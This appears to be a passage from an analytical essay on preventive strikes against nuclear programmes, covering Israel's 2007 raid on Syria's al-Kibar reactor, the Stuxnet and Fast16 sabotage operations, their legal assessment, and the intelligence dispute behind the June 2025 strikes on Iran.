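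Secrecy also lowers the amount of evidence an attacker needs. With the invented values used earlier (H at 1,000 and d at 0.5), an attack with an expected downside of 150 is worthwhile only if p is above 0.30. If secrecy halves that downside to 75 by making war less likely, the threshold falls to 0.15. A government that can strike quietly can therefore justify acting on a weaker suspicion, and it does not have to defend its evidence in public if the suspicion proves wrong.

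The secrecy hindered the inspectors because the IAEA received the American intelligence only in April 2008. By then, Syrian crews had removed equipment at night and under tarpaulins, blown up what remained of the building on 10 October 2007, and buried the site before the end of that month. They later put up a new building on top. The demolition briefly exposed the concrete reactor vessel and the rooms for the heat exchangers, which matched the earlier photographs, so the cover-up strengthened the American case.

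Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, promised to investigate. In remarks reported by VOA, he said that Syria had been obliged to tell the agency it was planning and building the reactor. He also complained that the agency had been told too late, and that Israel had used force before inspectors could check the information.

### What silence proves in law

Yadlin calls the international response to the raid "supportive" and gives several reasons for it: North Korea had supplied the reactor, Syria had hidden it from the IAEA, Israel had informed its main allies beforehand, and Israel had not claimed responsibility. These reasons explain why few governments protested, but they do not show that the rest thought the raid was lawful.

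Other states' silence after the 2007 strike does not count as acceptance of a legal rule, because Israel made no legal claim for them to accept. Article 51 of the UN Charter requires states to report any use of force in self-defence to the Security Council immediately, and Israel could not do that while refusing to admit the attack. Other governments may also have kept quiet for political reasons, such as dislike of Assad, relief that the reactor was gone, or fear of helping to start a war.

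The silence is somewhat stronger evidence of acceptance after April 2008, when the United States made the facts public, and even stronger after Israel acknowledged the strike in 2018. It still falls well short of the near-universal acceptance that Gill requires, and not every state was silent. *Iran Statement at IAEA BoG* (2026) condemns the attack and says that Iran has done so consistently for more than a decade. Iran has an obvious interest in the question, but its protests make it harder to describe the response as general consent.

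Israel's legal case was stronger than in 1981 in only one respect, which was that Syria had concealed a reactor it was required to declare. Nobody had found a reprocessing plant, so any Syrian nuclear attack was at least years away. Israel would also have had trouble showing necessity when its closest ally was proposing another way to stop the reactor.

### The IAEA's findings, 2008–2026

IAEA inspectors found uranium particles in samples taken at al-Kibar in 2008. Othman said the particles came from Israeli munitions, but the agency concluded that their chemical composition did not fit that explanation. In May 2011 it judged that the building was "very likely" a reactor. The next month its Board of Governors found Syria in breach of its obligations and referred the matter to the Security Council. After the Osiraq strike, by contrast, the IAEA and the Council had condemned Israel.

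Syria let inspectors see much more after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. According to Arms Control Association (2025), the IAEA reported in September 2025 that samples from one of three related locations contained particles of processed natural uranium, some consistent with converting ore concentrate to uranium oxide. In July 2026 the new government disclosed a hidden store. *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports that inspectors had to tear down walls to reach it.

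The store held about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, about 55 of them in fuel rods. The Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) describes the IAEA's confidential report of 1 September. The report lists a plant that made fuel and a location connected with "planned reprocessing activities", and says that cooling equipment uncovered at al-Kibar was consistent with a reactor. On 9 September the Board agreed by consensus to end its finding against Syria. News agencies differ on how certain the IAEA now is. The Associated Press treats the reactor as established, while Reuters' *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* says the report still uses the words "very likely".

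These discoveries supply some of the evidence that reporters found missing in 2008. Syria had fuel for the reactor and apparently some plan to reprocess it, which makes a weapons purpose more probable than the public evidence did then. But nobody has reported a working reprocessing plant, separated plutonium or a bomb design. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, called the reactor "almost completed" and very efficient at making material for weapons, but said Syria's intentions "cannot be judged" (Murphy 2026, *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*). The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, said the report still left out the full scope of the reprocessing project and of North Korea's help (Zappei and Colborne 2026, *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*).

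### Why Syria did not rebuild

Nobody has found a second Syrian reactor, or any sign that Syria expanded its nuclear program as Iraq did after the Osiraq raid. By that measure, al-Kibar is the strongest example in favor of preventive strikes, but several other things also held Syria back.

The program depended on one reactor. Yadlin says Israel aimed at the main building because it expected any uranium in Syria to lose its value once the reactor was gone. That was largely right, since the fuel rods apparently lay unused for 19 years. But natural uranium metal remains useful to anyone with another reactor to put it in, and Israel did not treat everything left over as harmless. Ynet's *73 tons of uranium revealed at secret nuclear site in Syria* reports that shortly after Assad fell, Israel bombed the entrances to Site 99, where Israeli officials say he had stored material from the al-Kibar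 project.

Syria also depended on a foreign supplier, North Korea, but this explains less of the outcome than Iraq's dependence on France did. A former director of Syria's military research centre told the broadcaster Al Sharq in 2026 that North Korea had provided "the most important part of the expertise, design and technical assistance". Rebuilding would have been difficult without North Korea, but the Americans reported in 2008 that it was still helping Syria after the raid. Syria was also less dependent on its supplier than Iraq had been, because it made the reactor's fuel itself, while Iraq had relied on French fuel.

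On 1 August 2008, the year after the raid, Israeli commandos shot dead Mohammed Suleiman, the general whom Israel held responsible for the reactor project. His death and the IAEA's investigation, which also began in 2008, may both have made rebuilding harder, and it is impossible to separate their effects from those of the raid.

The civil war that began in 2011 is the strongest rival explanation. Syria took about six years to build the first reactor, from 2001 to 2007, so a replacement started immediately after the raid would have been finished in about 2013, two years into the war. The war explains why Syria never completed a second reactor, but not why nobody has found evidence that Syria began one in the three and a half years before the war. Yadlin accepts that destroying a reactor can by itself delay a program by only a few years, and he credits the war with making the delay last. The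 raid probably stopped Syria from having a working reactor when the war broke out, and the war was then the main obstacle to building another.

Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized much of Syria and Iraq during the war, later captured the area around al-Kibar. Yadlin argues that without the raid it could have obtained fissile material and perhaps a nuclear weapon. A weapon is less plausible than fissile material, because Islamic State would still have had to reprocess the spent fuel. Assad might also have moved the fuel, or defended a working reactor much harder than he defended an abandoned site. Even so, the raid removed the serious danger of Islamic State capturing a reactor full of radioactive fuel. Israel could not have weighed this benefit in 2007, years before the war that brought Islamic State to Deir ez-Zor.

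## Stuxnet and the sabotage of Iran's centrifuges

In the autumn of 2007, around the time that Israel bombed Syria's al-Kibar reactor, a Dutch mole installed malware at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. Outsiders discovered it almost three years later and named it Stuxnet. Natanz was a much harder target than a single reactor. It had two underground halls with room for 50,000 centrifuges, and Iran could build replacements and retaliate against anyone who bombed the plant. David Sanger of The New York Times, quoted in GBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012), wrote that the attackers used code to do what had previously required bombs or agents with explosives.

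### What the malware did

Iran's first centrifuge model, the IR-1, broke easily. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) cites officials close to the IAEA who said that up to 10 percent of the machines could fail in an ordinary year. A saboteur could therefore break quite a few more before anyone suspected an attack.

The plant's control systems had no internet connection, so someone had to carry the malware in. It then took over some of the industrial controllers that ran the centrifuges. An early version closed valves, which raised the pressure inside the machines. It did this in only six of the 18 cascades (linked groups of centrifuges) in a module, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013). The institute does not know why the attackers spared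 the rest, but notes that they could have damaged many machines this way without alarming the operators. A later version, active by 2009, changed the centrifuges' speed. In both cases the operators saw normal readings while their machines wore out or broke.

### Who made it

There were good clues that Stuxnet targeted Iran's IR-1 centrifuges. Its code contained a motor speed almost identical to their normal one, and Iran had far more infected computers than other countries. The code did not identify its authors, so the evidence about them comes mainly from officials who told reporters that they had taken part.

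*Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012) reported that the operation began under President Bush with the code name Olympic Games, and that President Obama accelerated it. The US National Security Agency and a secret Israeli unit wrote the malware together. *Stuxnet was Work of U.S. and Israeli Experts* (Small Wars Journal, 2012) excerpts a similar account that The Washington Post published the same week. Sanger and the Post may have shared some sources, so the Post's account is weaker confirmation than it seems.

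The federal investigation into Sanger's sources also supports his account, because the government would have had little reason to pursue a leak if the story were invented. In 2016 General James Cartwright, a former vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pleaded guilty to lying to investigators about his contacts with reporters. But neither the United States nor Israel has formally admitted making Stuxnet.

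### Sabotage as an alternative to bombing

In November 2004 Iran suspended its enrichment work while it negotiated with the European Union. The talks broke down in August 2005, and Iran announced that it would start enriching at Natanz. Sanger writes that by 2006 Bush saw few good options. He could accept an Iranian enrichment industry or bomb it, and American forces were already fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan.

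*Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, a 2026 article by the journalist Kim Zetter in Zero Day, reports that the attackers registered internet addresses for Stuxnet in November 2005 and tested the sabotage in the United States early in 2006. After seeing the results, Bush understood that the operation could succeed and authorised it. The attackers wanted to slow enrichment through gradual damage that Iranian engineers could not explain, which would give diplomats time to bring Iran back to negotiations.

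American officials worked closely with Israel on the sabotage both because the operation needed Israel's excellent intelligence on Natanz and because they wanted to keep Israel from bombing the plant. An Israeli government that helped run the sabotage and could see it working would find it harder to argue that an air strike was the only option left.

Israel's deadline for striking Osiraq and al-Kibar was each reactor's expected start-up. The threshold of danger was much vaguer for Iran's centrifuge plant, which had no such deadline because centrifuge plants hold no highly radioactive spent fuel. The sabotage began while Iran was still installing its first module of about 3,000 centrifuges, long before it could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb.

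Bush could act on such a distant danger because he expected the attack to have few adverse consequences. In the attack condition, p × d × H > C, even a small d can be enough if C is also small. With the invented values used earlier (H at 1,000 and p at 0.4), sabotage that averts only 5 percent of the harm meets the condition if C is below 20. For an air strike that risked a regional war, C would be far above 20. Preventing an Israeli strike was a further benefit, which the formula leaves out.

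The political scientist Jon Lindsay argues in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) that cyber operations are most attractive when deterrence is intact. A government that fears retaliation for an open attack looks for one it can deny.

### How many centrifuges broke

Nobody outside Iran has a full count of the centrifuges Stuxnet destroyed. Albright and colleagues estimated the number from the IAEA's quarterly reports, which recorded how many cascades were enriching uranium, how many were under vacuum without uranium, and how many Iran had only installed. The problems were concentrated in the plant's second module, which had 18 cascades of 164 centrifuges each.

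In June 2009, 12 of the module's 18 cascades were enriching uranium. That number fell to ten by August and six by November. In February 2010, inspectors reported that Iran had disconnected 11 cascades, a total of 1,804 centrifuges. Albright and colleagues concluded that Iran had replaced about 1,000 broken centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the 8,692 then installed. At the ordinary failure rate of up to 10 percent a year, the whole module should have lost no more than about 300 annually.

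The case that Stuxnet caused these losses is circumstantial. Iran's nuclear chief, Ali Akbar Salehi, said in November 2010 that a virus had reached nuclear sites "one year and several months ago", which fits the dates. But the institute could not confirm that the plant used the equipment the malware looked for, and even the IAEA did not know what was installed. Albright and colleagues also considered it possible that faulty parts had caused a mass failure, but that would not explain why the machines had run for months before they broke.

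Sanger's sources gave a different date. *Olympische Spiele*, an article on the German site Netzpolitik, quotes a passage in which he writes that the last of a series of attacks temporarily took out nearly 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges then spinning. He dates this attack to a few weeks after the worm became public, in summer 2010. The totals differ because 5,000 counts spinning machines and 8,692 counts installed ones. The dates are at least six months apart, and the IAEA's figures support the earlier one. There may have been two losses of similar size, or the officials may have misremembered when the damage happened.

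### How much time Iran lost

Iran's output of low-enriched uranium rose while the centrifuges were failing. Albright and colleagues found that it increased significantly between November 2009 and February 2010 and that Iran then sustained the increase. Many of the disconnected cascades had probably stopped enriching months earlier, so removing them would not have reduced output further. Operators may also have repaired the productive cascades first. The Washington Post reported in February 2011 that hundreds of new machines had arrived to replace the broken ones despite international sanctions (summarised in Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack*, 2011).

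Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kg in 2008 to 8,271 kg in 2013, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group. This nearly tenfold rise, which critics of Stuxnet often cite, is weaker evidence against the sabotage's effectiveness than they think. A stockpile grows as long as any centrifuges are running, so it would have grown even if the sabotage had cut output by half.

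Output per machine is a better measure. *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz* (Albright and Walrond, 2011) found that Iran's production had risen to about 150 kg a month, but that this took 5,860 centrifuges, disproportionately more than a year before. The machines were therefore performing worse a year after Stuxnet became public. Lasting damage, cautious operation or the ageing of a poor design could explain this.

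At that rate, 1,000 centrifuges would make about 26 kg a month. If the breakages had left Iran without 1,000 working machines for six months, the direct loss would have been roughly 154 kg, or one month of the plant's output.

Estimates of the total delay are much longer. *Stuxnet*, an article in Inquiries Journal, reports that US officials claimed 18 months to two years. Help Net Security's *Researcher offers new perspective on Stuxnet-wielding sabotage program* reports that Ralph Langner, a German expert on industrial control systems who analysed the code, put the delay at more than two years. The officials had a reason to make the operation look successful, and Langner's analysis of the code could show what the attackers meant to do but not how the Iranians responded. If either estimate is right, most of the delay must have come from something other than the loss of 1,000 machines.

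Ivanka Barzashka of King's College London doubts that Stuxnet caused much delay. *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka 2013) reviewed the public data and found the evidence of damage "circumstantial and inconclusive". She also argues that Stuxnet may have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses at the plant that Iranian engineers might otherwise have missed. Datamation's *Stuxnet May Have Strengthened Iran's Nuclear Capabilities* quotes her as saying that Iran raised its weapons potential "while the world thought its nuclear programme had been set back". Braut-Hegghammer gave the same warning about air strikes.

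Barzashka also thinks the attackers chose the wrong moment. Iran was not making weapons-grade uranium in 2009, and Firstpost's *Stuxnet virus strengthened Iranian nuclear programme* quotes her view that sabotage could have gained valuable time if it had been doing so. Her criticism is reasonable if the attackers could use the malware only once. But they wanted to gain time for talks and keep Israel from bombing Iran, and both aims required results well before Iran was close to a bomb. Waiting would also have risked someone finding the malware first.

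Her claim that Iran came out ahead is harder to accept. Iran learned to protect its computers, but it would have needed much less protection if nobody had attacked them. The public record supports a more modest conclusion, close to Lindsay's view that Stuxnet produced at best "a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate".

No one can show that the slowdown achieved its political purpose, either. Israel did not bomb Natanz in those years, and Iran agreed to freeze parts of its program in November 2013. But by then sanctions had become much harsher and assassins had killed several Iranian nuclear scientists, so the malware's effect cannot be isolated.

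### Why a hidden fault costs more than a broken machine

Iran's engineers did not know that malware was breaking their centrifuges, so they had to suspect everything else, including the metal, the bearings, the assembly workers and their own understanding of the design. Installing new centrifuges did not solve the problem, because the malware could break those too. If Iran had known the cause, it could have cleaned its computers and then replaced the broken centrifuges.

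In an interview posted by the Belfer Center, Sanger said that for the first couple of years the Iranians "only knew that their centrifuges were failing". His sources described operators who shut down whole cascades of 164 machines after a few failed, and managers who dismissed staff. If three machines broke and operators shut down the whole cascade for a month to look for the cause, they would lose 164 machine-months of work, while replacing the three machines might have taken a few days.

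Langner thinks the attackers planned for this. He calls Stuxnet a "low-yield weapon", meant to shorten the centrifuges' lives and make the Iranians believe the control systems were beyond their understanding. He argues that the attackers could have destroyed the machines all at once, but that Iran would have recovered sooner because it could build new ones quickly. His account of the design is persuasive, since attackers who wanted maximum destruction would be unlikely to have spared two-thirds of a module. His claim about recovery time is more speculative, because nobody knows how many months the engineers spent on false leads.

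Some of Stuxnet's effect lasted after Iran found the malware. Zero Day reports that engineers lost confidence in their equipment and suspected sabotage whenever something went wrong. The original fault had been hard to find because the sabotage was secret, but once it was disclosed, the Iranians had a reason to distrust even equipment that nobody had tampered with.

### The effort behind it

Lindsay argues that the complexity of an attack like Stuxnet makes offence harder and defence easier than people assume, and that cyber capabilities add a little to the power of states that are already strong. Many other writers took Stuxnet as proof that cyber weapons would let weak states or small groups cripple strong states using few resources.

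The history of the operation supports him. The attackers spent about two years preparing before the malware reached Iran. They needed details of the plant's equipment that Iran had kept from the IAEA, centrifuges to test the code on, and someone who could get inside the plant. They also had to keep revising the malware as the plant changed. Two of the world's most capable intelligence services worked together on the operation, and by the most favourable estimates they delayed Iran by about two years.

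Stuxnet was probably one part of a larger campaign. In April 2026 the security firm SentinelOne published an analysis of Fast16, a sabotage program that dates from about 2005. According to SecurityWeek, SentinelOne suspects American authorship partly because the name appears in tools stolen from the National Security Agency and leaked in 2017. The next month Symantec reported in *Fast16* that the program was designed to falsify computer simulations of the explosions used to set off a nuclear weapon.

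Fast16 targeted weapon design, which air strikes mostly leave intact. Its false results could have led engineers to distrust a sound design or spend months on a fault that did not exist.

Whether it succeeded is unknown. David Albright told Zero Day that the engineers would probably not have noticed anything odd in their graphs. Symantec is less sure, because an expert might have spotted inconsistencies. Its researchers found that the attackers added support for an older version of the simulation software after they had already supported a newer one, which suggests the users had gone back to the older version when their results looked wrong.

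The target is also uncertain. Albright thinks the timing and the focus on uranium point to Iran, but he cannot rule out North Korea or possibly Syria. If it was Iran, Fast16 may have hit a program that had already shrunk. US intelligence concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons work in 2003, while Israeli and German agencies believed it had resumed in 2005. Albright thinks some research continued on a much smaller scale, mostly on computers. In that case, sabotage could have been unusually effective, because the engineers had no physical tests to check their simulations against. Alternatively, it could have delayed work that would not have led to a weapon anyway.

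### Discovery and escape

Stuxnet became public in the summer of 2010 after it spread beyond Natanz and infected computers around the world. Sanger's sources blamed a programming error. The Langner Group's *To kill a centrifuge* notes that the later version was simpler and much less carefully hidden than the first, and suggests that Stuxnet's makers worried less about discovery because they had become interested in testing a new kind of weapon as well as in delaying Iran. Both explanations could be partly true, since a less cautious team is more likely to release a version that spreads too far.

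The escaped copies caused some computers to crash but did little physical damage, because the attackers had designed the malware to attack industrial equipment only where it matched the intended target. But they had lost control of where it spread, and anyone, including Iran, could now obtain a copy and study it.

Obama decided to continue the attacks after Stuxnet escaped. According to Sanger, he worried that if the United States admitted using such weapons, other states and hackers would cite it to justify their own attacks.

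### The law

The fullest legal assessment of Stuxnet is in the *Tallinn Manual* (2013), written by about twenty experts whom a NATO-affiliated centre in Estonia had invited to study how existing law applies to cyber warfare. They agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force because it physically damaged equipment, and the law treats such damage the same whether a bomb or a computer caused it. They disagreed about whether it was also an armed attack.

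The difference determines how the victim may respond. Article 51 of the UN Charter allows forcible self-defence only against an armed attack, and in the Nicaragua case the International Court of Justice reserved that term for the gravest uses of force. Some of the Tallinn experts thought the damage to the centrifuges was grave enough. If the others were right, Iran had suffered an unlawful use of force but had no right to respond with force. The United States has long rejected this distinction and holds that a state may defend itself against any unlawful use of force, a rule under which Iran could have claimed a right to strike back.

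The attackers offered no legal defence, and any they had offered would have been weak. The Security Council had demanded since 2006 that Iran suspend enrichment, but had not authorised force. Self-defence would have required an armed attack that was at least imminent, and the US government's own analysts believed Iran had stopped its weapons work years before. Stuxnet is easier to defend as proportionate, since it was aimed narrowly at the enrichment plant and there are no reports that it killed anyone.

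Iran made little use of its legal position. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted problems with "a limited number of our centrifuges", and Salehi said that Iran had found the virus before it could do harm. Having denied serious damage, Iran could hardly claim to have suffered an armed attack. It may have wanted to avoid embarrassment or war, or to conceal how well the sabotage had worked. It also had little reason to expect sympathy from the Security Council, which was imposing sanctions on it.

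Other governments said almost nothing about whether Stuxnet was lawful. As after al-Kibar, their silence is poor evidence that they accepted a new rule, but it does show that covert sabotage can avoid the diplomatic penalties of an air raid. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's attack on Osiraq within two weeks but has never condemned Stuxnet.

### Retaliation and further sabotage

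Iran built up its own cyber forces after Stuxnet. In January 2013 General William Shelton, who oversaw the US Air Force's cyber operations, said the attack on Natanz had prompted the buildup. In August 2012 malware erased data on tens of thousands of computers at Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, and US officials blamed Iran. Between 2011 and 2013 hackers repeatedly overwhelmed the websites of American banks, and the United States later charged seven Iranians over those attacks.

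Stuxnet does not fully explain these attacks. Other malware had erased data at Iran's own oil ministry in April 2012, a closer model for the attack on Aramco, and the bank attacks took place while sanctions were cutting Iran off from international finance. Still, Iran's retaliation was costly without being military, and much of the cost fell on private companies that had nothing to do with Natanz.

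Lindsay now treats Stuxnet as one part of two decades of covert campaigns. In July 2020 an explosion and fire at Natanz destroyed about three-quarters of a newly opened centrifuge assembly plant, according to Zero Day's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*. In April 2021 another explosion cut the site's power, and Iranian officials acknowledged damage to centrifuges after early reports of no harm. The saboteurs had gone back to explosives, which broke machines faster than malware had but made it obvious to the Iranians that they were under attack.

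## The decision to bomb Iran in June 2025

In April 2021, days after the second explosion at Natanz, Iran began enriching uranium to 60% uranium-235, its highest level yet. By June 2025 it had enough of this uranium to make about ten bombs if it were enriched a little further. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, missile forces and military leaders on 13 June, and the United States joined on 22 June. Neither government claimed that Iran already had a bomb, and American intelligence agencies did not think it was building one.

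### From the 2015 agreement to the 2025 talks

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit enrichment and accept closer inspection in return for relief from sanctions. President Donald Trump announced in May 2018 that the United States was leaving the agreement. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records that Iran began to drop its commitments one by one a year later and stopped applying them altogether in February 2021.

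Inspectors still visited Iran's declared enrichment plants, but Iran no longer let them into its centrifuge workshops. In June 2022 it also removed the monitoring equipment that the International Atomic Energy Agency had installed under the 2015 nuclear deal. After that, inspectors could not tell how many centrifuges Iran was making, so they could not rule out a secret enrichment plant.

In spring 2025 the United States and Iran negotiated indirectly through Oman. Trump wanted Iran to give up enrichment entirely, and Iran refused. The next round was due on 15 June, two days after the bombing began.

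### What the inspectors had found

On 31 May the IAEA reported that, after a long investigation, it had concluded that three sites Iran had never declared were part of a structured nuclear program that ran until the early 2000s. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* stresses that the agency also found "no credible indications" of such a program continuing. The agency was still seriously concerned that Iran was the only state without nuclear weapons producing uranium enriched to 60%. It also noted that former senior officials kept saying Iran had every capability it needed to make a bomb.

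Israel replied that enrichment at this level had "no civilian justification whatsoever", as Euronews (2025) reported. Iran told the agency that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not prohibit 60% enrichment and that inspectors monitored the entire stockpile. Iran was right about the treaty, which sets no limit on enrichment, but that does not explain why it wanted the material. It may have wanted leverage in the negotiations, a shorter route to a bomb, or both.

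On 12 June the IAEA's Board of Governors found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement. DW reports that three of the 35 members voted against (Russia, China and Burkina Faso), eleven abstained and two did not vote, which leaves 19 in favour. *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the resolution, mainly concerns Iran's failure since 2019 to explain uranium particles and missing material from the old undeclared sites. The Board added that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material to weapons. It did not find that Iran was building a weapon, and it expressed support for the talks with the United States. Even so, the inspectors' findings supported Israel's case far more than they had in 1981, when the IAEA found no breach by Iraq.

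Iran responded the same day by writing to the IAEA that it "intends to establish" a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and that inspectors could examine the design information there. It also planned to install more advanced centrifuges in six cascades at Fordow, its enrichment plant under a mountain. The agency answered that its inspectors would come to Isfahan on 13 June, but they cancelled the visit when the bombing began that day.

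That visit might have shown whether the plant was an empty hall or nearly ready to run. *Disruption or Dismantlement*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the new site as already built, while Iran's letter mentioned only an intention. As of November 2026, the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

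Israel could reasonably worry about a new plant that Iran could fill with centrifuges nobody had counted. But the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *What Led to the Strike Against Iran's Nuclear Project* (2025) reports that the Israeli government decided on the operation on 9 June, three days before Iran's letter and the Board's vote, so neither can have caused the attack.

### How far 60% is from weapons grade

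The IAEA later estimated that on 13 June Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. It based this figure on Iran's declarations, its own checks up to 12 June, and how the plants had been running. The calculations that follow are the author's own.

According to the Jerusalem Post, the IAEA counts about 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60% as enough for one bomb. That amount contains 25.2 kg of uranium-235, roughly one significant quantity. Iran's stockpile of 440.9 kg was therefore enough for about ten bombs. It had grown by 32.3 kg since mid-May, a pace that added enough for another bomb about every five weeks.

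Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units, which they calculate from a value function:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

where x is the share of uranium-235. The work in any enrichment step is the value of the product plus the value of the waste minus the value of the starting material, with each value multiplied by the mass concerned.

Suppose Iran turns 60% uranium into 90% uranium and leaves waste that still contains 20% uranium-235. For each kilogram of product, it needs 1.75 kg of starting material and has 0.75 kg of waste left over. The function gives V(0.90) = 1.758, V(0.20) = 0.832 and V(0.60) = 0.081, so the work is

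1.758 + (0.75 × 0.832) − (1.75 × 0.081) = 2.24 units.

Making the same kilogram from natural uranium, with waste at 0.3%, takes about 193 units, so the step from 60% to 90% is about 1% of the total work. If Iran also ran this step with waste at 0.3%, to lose less uranium-235, it would take about 4.5 units, or 2.4% of the total.

The last step is so small because most of the work is removing uranium-238, and most of the uranium-238 is gone by then. A plant needs about 218 kg of natural uranium to make one kilogram at 90%, but less than 2 kg of uranium already at 60%. If the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235 throughout, about 71% of the work is done when the uranium reaches 5%, and about 90% when it reaches 20%.

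General Michael Kurilla, the head of US Central Command, said in a statement to the Senate on 10 June that Iran could make its first 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium in roughly a week, and enough for up to ten weapons in three weeks. American officials had put Iran's breakout time, the time needed for the first 25 kg, at one to two weeks since at least July 2024.

Even with 99% of the enrichment work done, Iran would still have had to make the uranium into metal parts, finish designing the weapon and assemble it. Most importantly, the 99% figure does not account for whether Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would decide to build a bomb.

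### Israel's evidence of weapons work

Israel claimed that Iran had started on these remaining steps. In *Operation Rising Lion*, the speech announcing the attack, Prime Minister Netanyahu (2025) said Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs and had recently taken new steps to turn it into weapons. (Nine fits the IAEA's mid-May figure of 408.6 kg, which is enough for 9.7 bombs at 42 kg per bomb.) He said Iran could have a weapon within a few months or a year. He also described Iran's growing missile force as an intolerable threat in itself.

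Netanyahu said that the hardest decision for any leader is "to thwart a danger before it is fully materialized". This describes prevention well, but Israel's official language was closer to pre-emption. *Statement by Ambassador Daniel Meron at the plenary*, given at the Conference on Disarmament, called the Iranian threat "existential and imminent".

The Economist's *Inside the spy dossier that led Israel to war* gives the fullest account of the intelligence that Israel shared with its allies, though the magazine relied on a source and did not see the documents. Iran ran a weapons program called AMAD until 2003. According to the dossier, AMAD's former director, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, formed a secret "Special Progress Group" of scientists in about 2019 to prepare Iran to build a bomb quickly if Khamenei ordered one. Israel assassinated Fakhrizadeh in November 2020, but the dossier claims that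 the group continued its work and sped it up at the end of 2024.

Two of the claims went further. Israel said the scientists had hidden some nuclear material from the IAEA, though it was unclear how enriched the material was. It also said they were about to meet the commanders of Iran's missile force for the first time, apparently to begin planning how to fit a warhead to a missile. David Albright told The Economist that Western intelligence agencies generally accepted most of the dossier, but that these two claims were new to him. Of all the claims, these two come closest to showing that Iran had decided to build a bomb, and nobody has publicly confirmed them.

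*The Israel–Iran War*, from the BESA Center, an Israeli research institute, describes a January 2025 military intelligence report that the weapons group had reassembled and was working on how to set off a nuclear explosion. *Israel Built Its Case for War with Iran on New Intelligence* (Ward, Seligman and Volz, 2025), in the Wall Street Journal, reports that Israel showed the Americans evidence of research on an explosive triggering system. According to the Latin Times, Israel also cited work on neutrons and on putting fissile material into an explosive device. The American officials accepted that Iran was doing research but did not conclude that it had decided to build a bomb.

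### What the Americans concluded

On 25 March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, told a Senate committee that "Iran is not building a nuclear weapon" and that Khamenei had not reauthorised the program he suspended in 2003. But *Trump, Gabbard Comments on Iran Nuclear Capability* (2025), an article by FactCheck.org, quotes the full passage, in which she also said that Iran's enriched uranium stockpile was unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons, and that Iranians had begun to openly discuss building a bomb, which she said had probably encouraged those in the government who wanted one.

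American analysts had already become more worried in 2024. That July they dropped their usual statement that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable bomb. In a September assessment, reprinted in The Iran Primer's *U.S. Intelligence on Iran's Nuclear Advances*, they concluded that Iran was not building a weapon but had taken steps that left it better placed to build one. According to CSIS, American and Israeli sources had detected work that included computer modelling, tests of explosives that detonate at several points, and neutron experiments. In February 2025 the United States and Israel reportedly found a group of Iranian scientists exploring a cruder design that would be faster to build.

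Trump rejected his agencies' conclusion. On 17 June he said of Gabbard, "I don't care what she said", and on 20 June he said his intelligence community was wrong. CBS News reports that Gabbard then said Iran could produce a weapon "within weeks to months" if it decided to finish one. This did not contradict her statement in March, since it still depended on Iran making that decision.

News reports gave very different American estimates of how close Iran was to a nuclear weapon. Lillis and Cohen (2025), in *Israel says Iran was racing toward a bomb*, reported for CNN that US intelligence thought Iran was up to three years from being able to make a weapon and deliver it to a target. The News, a Pakistani newspaper, carried a report in 2026 that the agencies' estimate before the war had been about three to six months for a bomb. Most of the difference arises because the first estimate includes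 the ability to deliver a weapon, while the second covers only making one.

| Source of the estimate | What Iran would have | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Kurilla | 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium | about 1 week |
| Mossad, according to CSIS | a crude nuclear device | 15 days |
| US intelligence, according to The News | weapons-grade uranium and a finished bomb | about 3–6 months |
| Netanyahu | a nuclear weapon | a few months to a year |
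| US intelligence, according to Lillis and Cohen | a weapon it could deliver to a target | up to 3 years |

The Mossad's figure is the hardest to reconcile with the others. CSIS attributes it to the Mossad's focus on a crude device, but the figure still leaves little more than a week for all the work after enrichment. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association told FactCheck.org that a crude device would take several months. Netanyahu's public estimate was much closer to the American estimates than to the Mossad's. Sherman (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found no support for Trump's claim that Iran was "weeks away" from a bomb. Experts told her that a bomb ready to launch would take anywhere from months to two years.

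### Capability and intent

Israeli and American analysts could therefore accept much the same facts about uranium, centrifuges and explosives research and still disagree about the danger. The Americans were judging whether Khamenei had decided to build a bomb, while Israel was more concerned with whether it could still stop him if he did.

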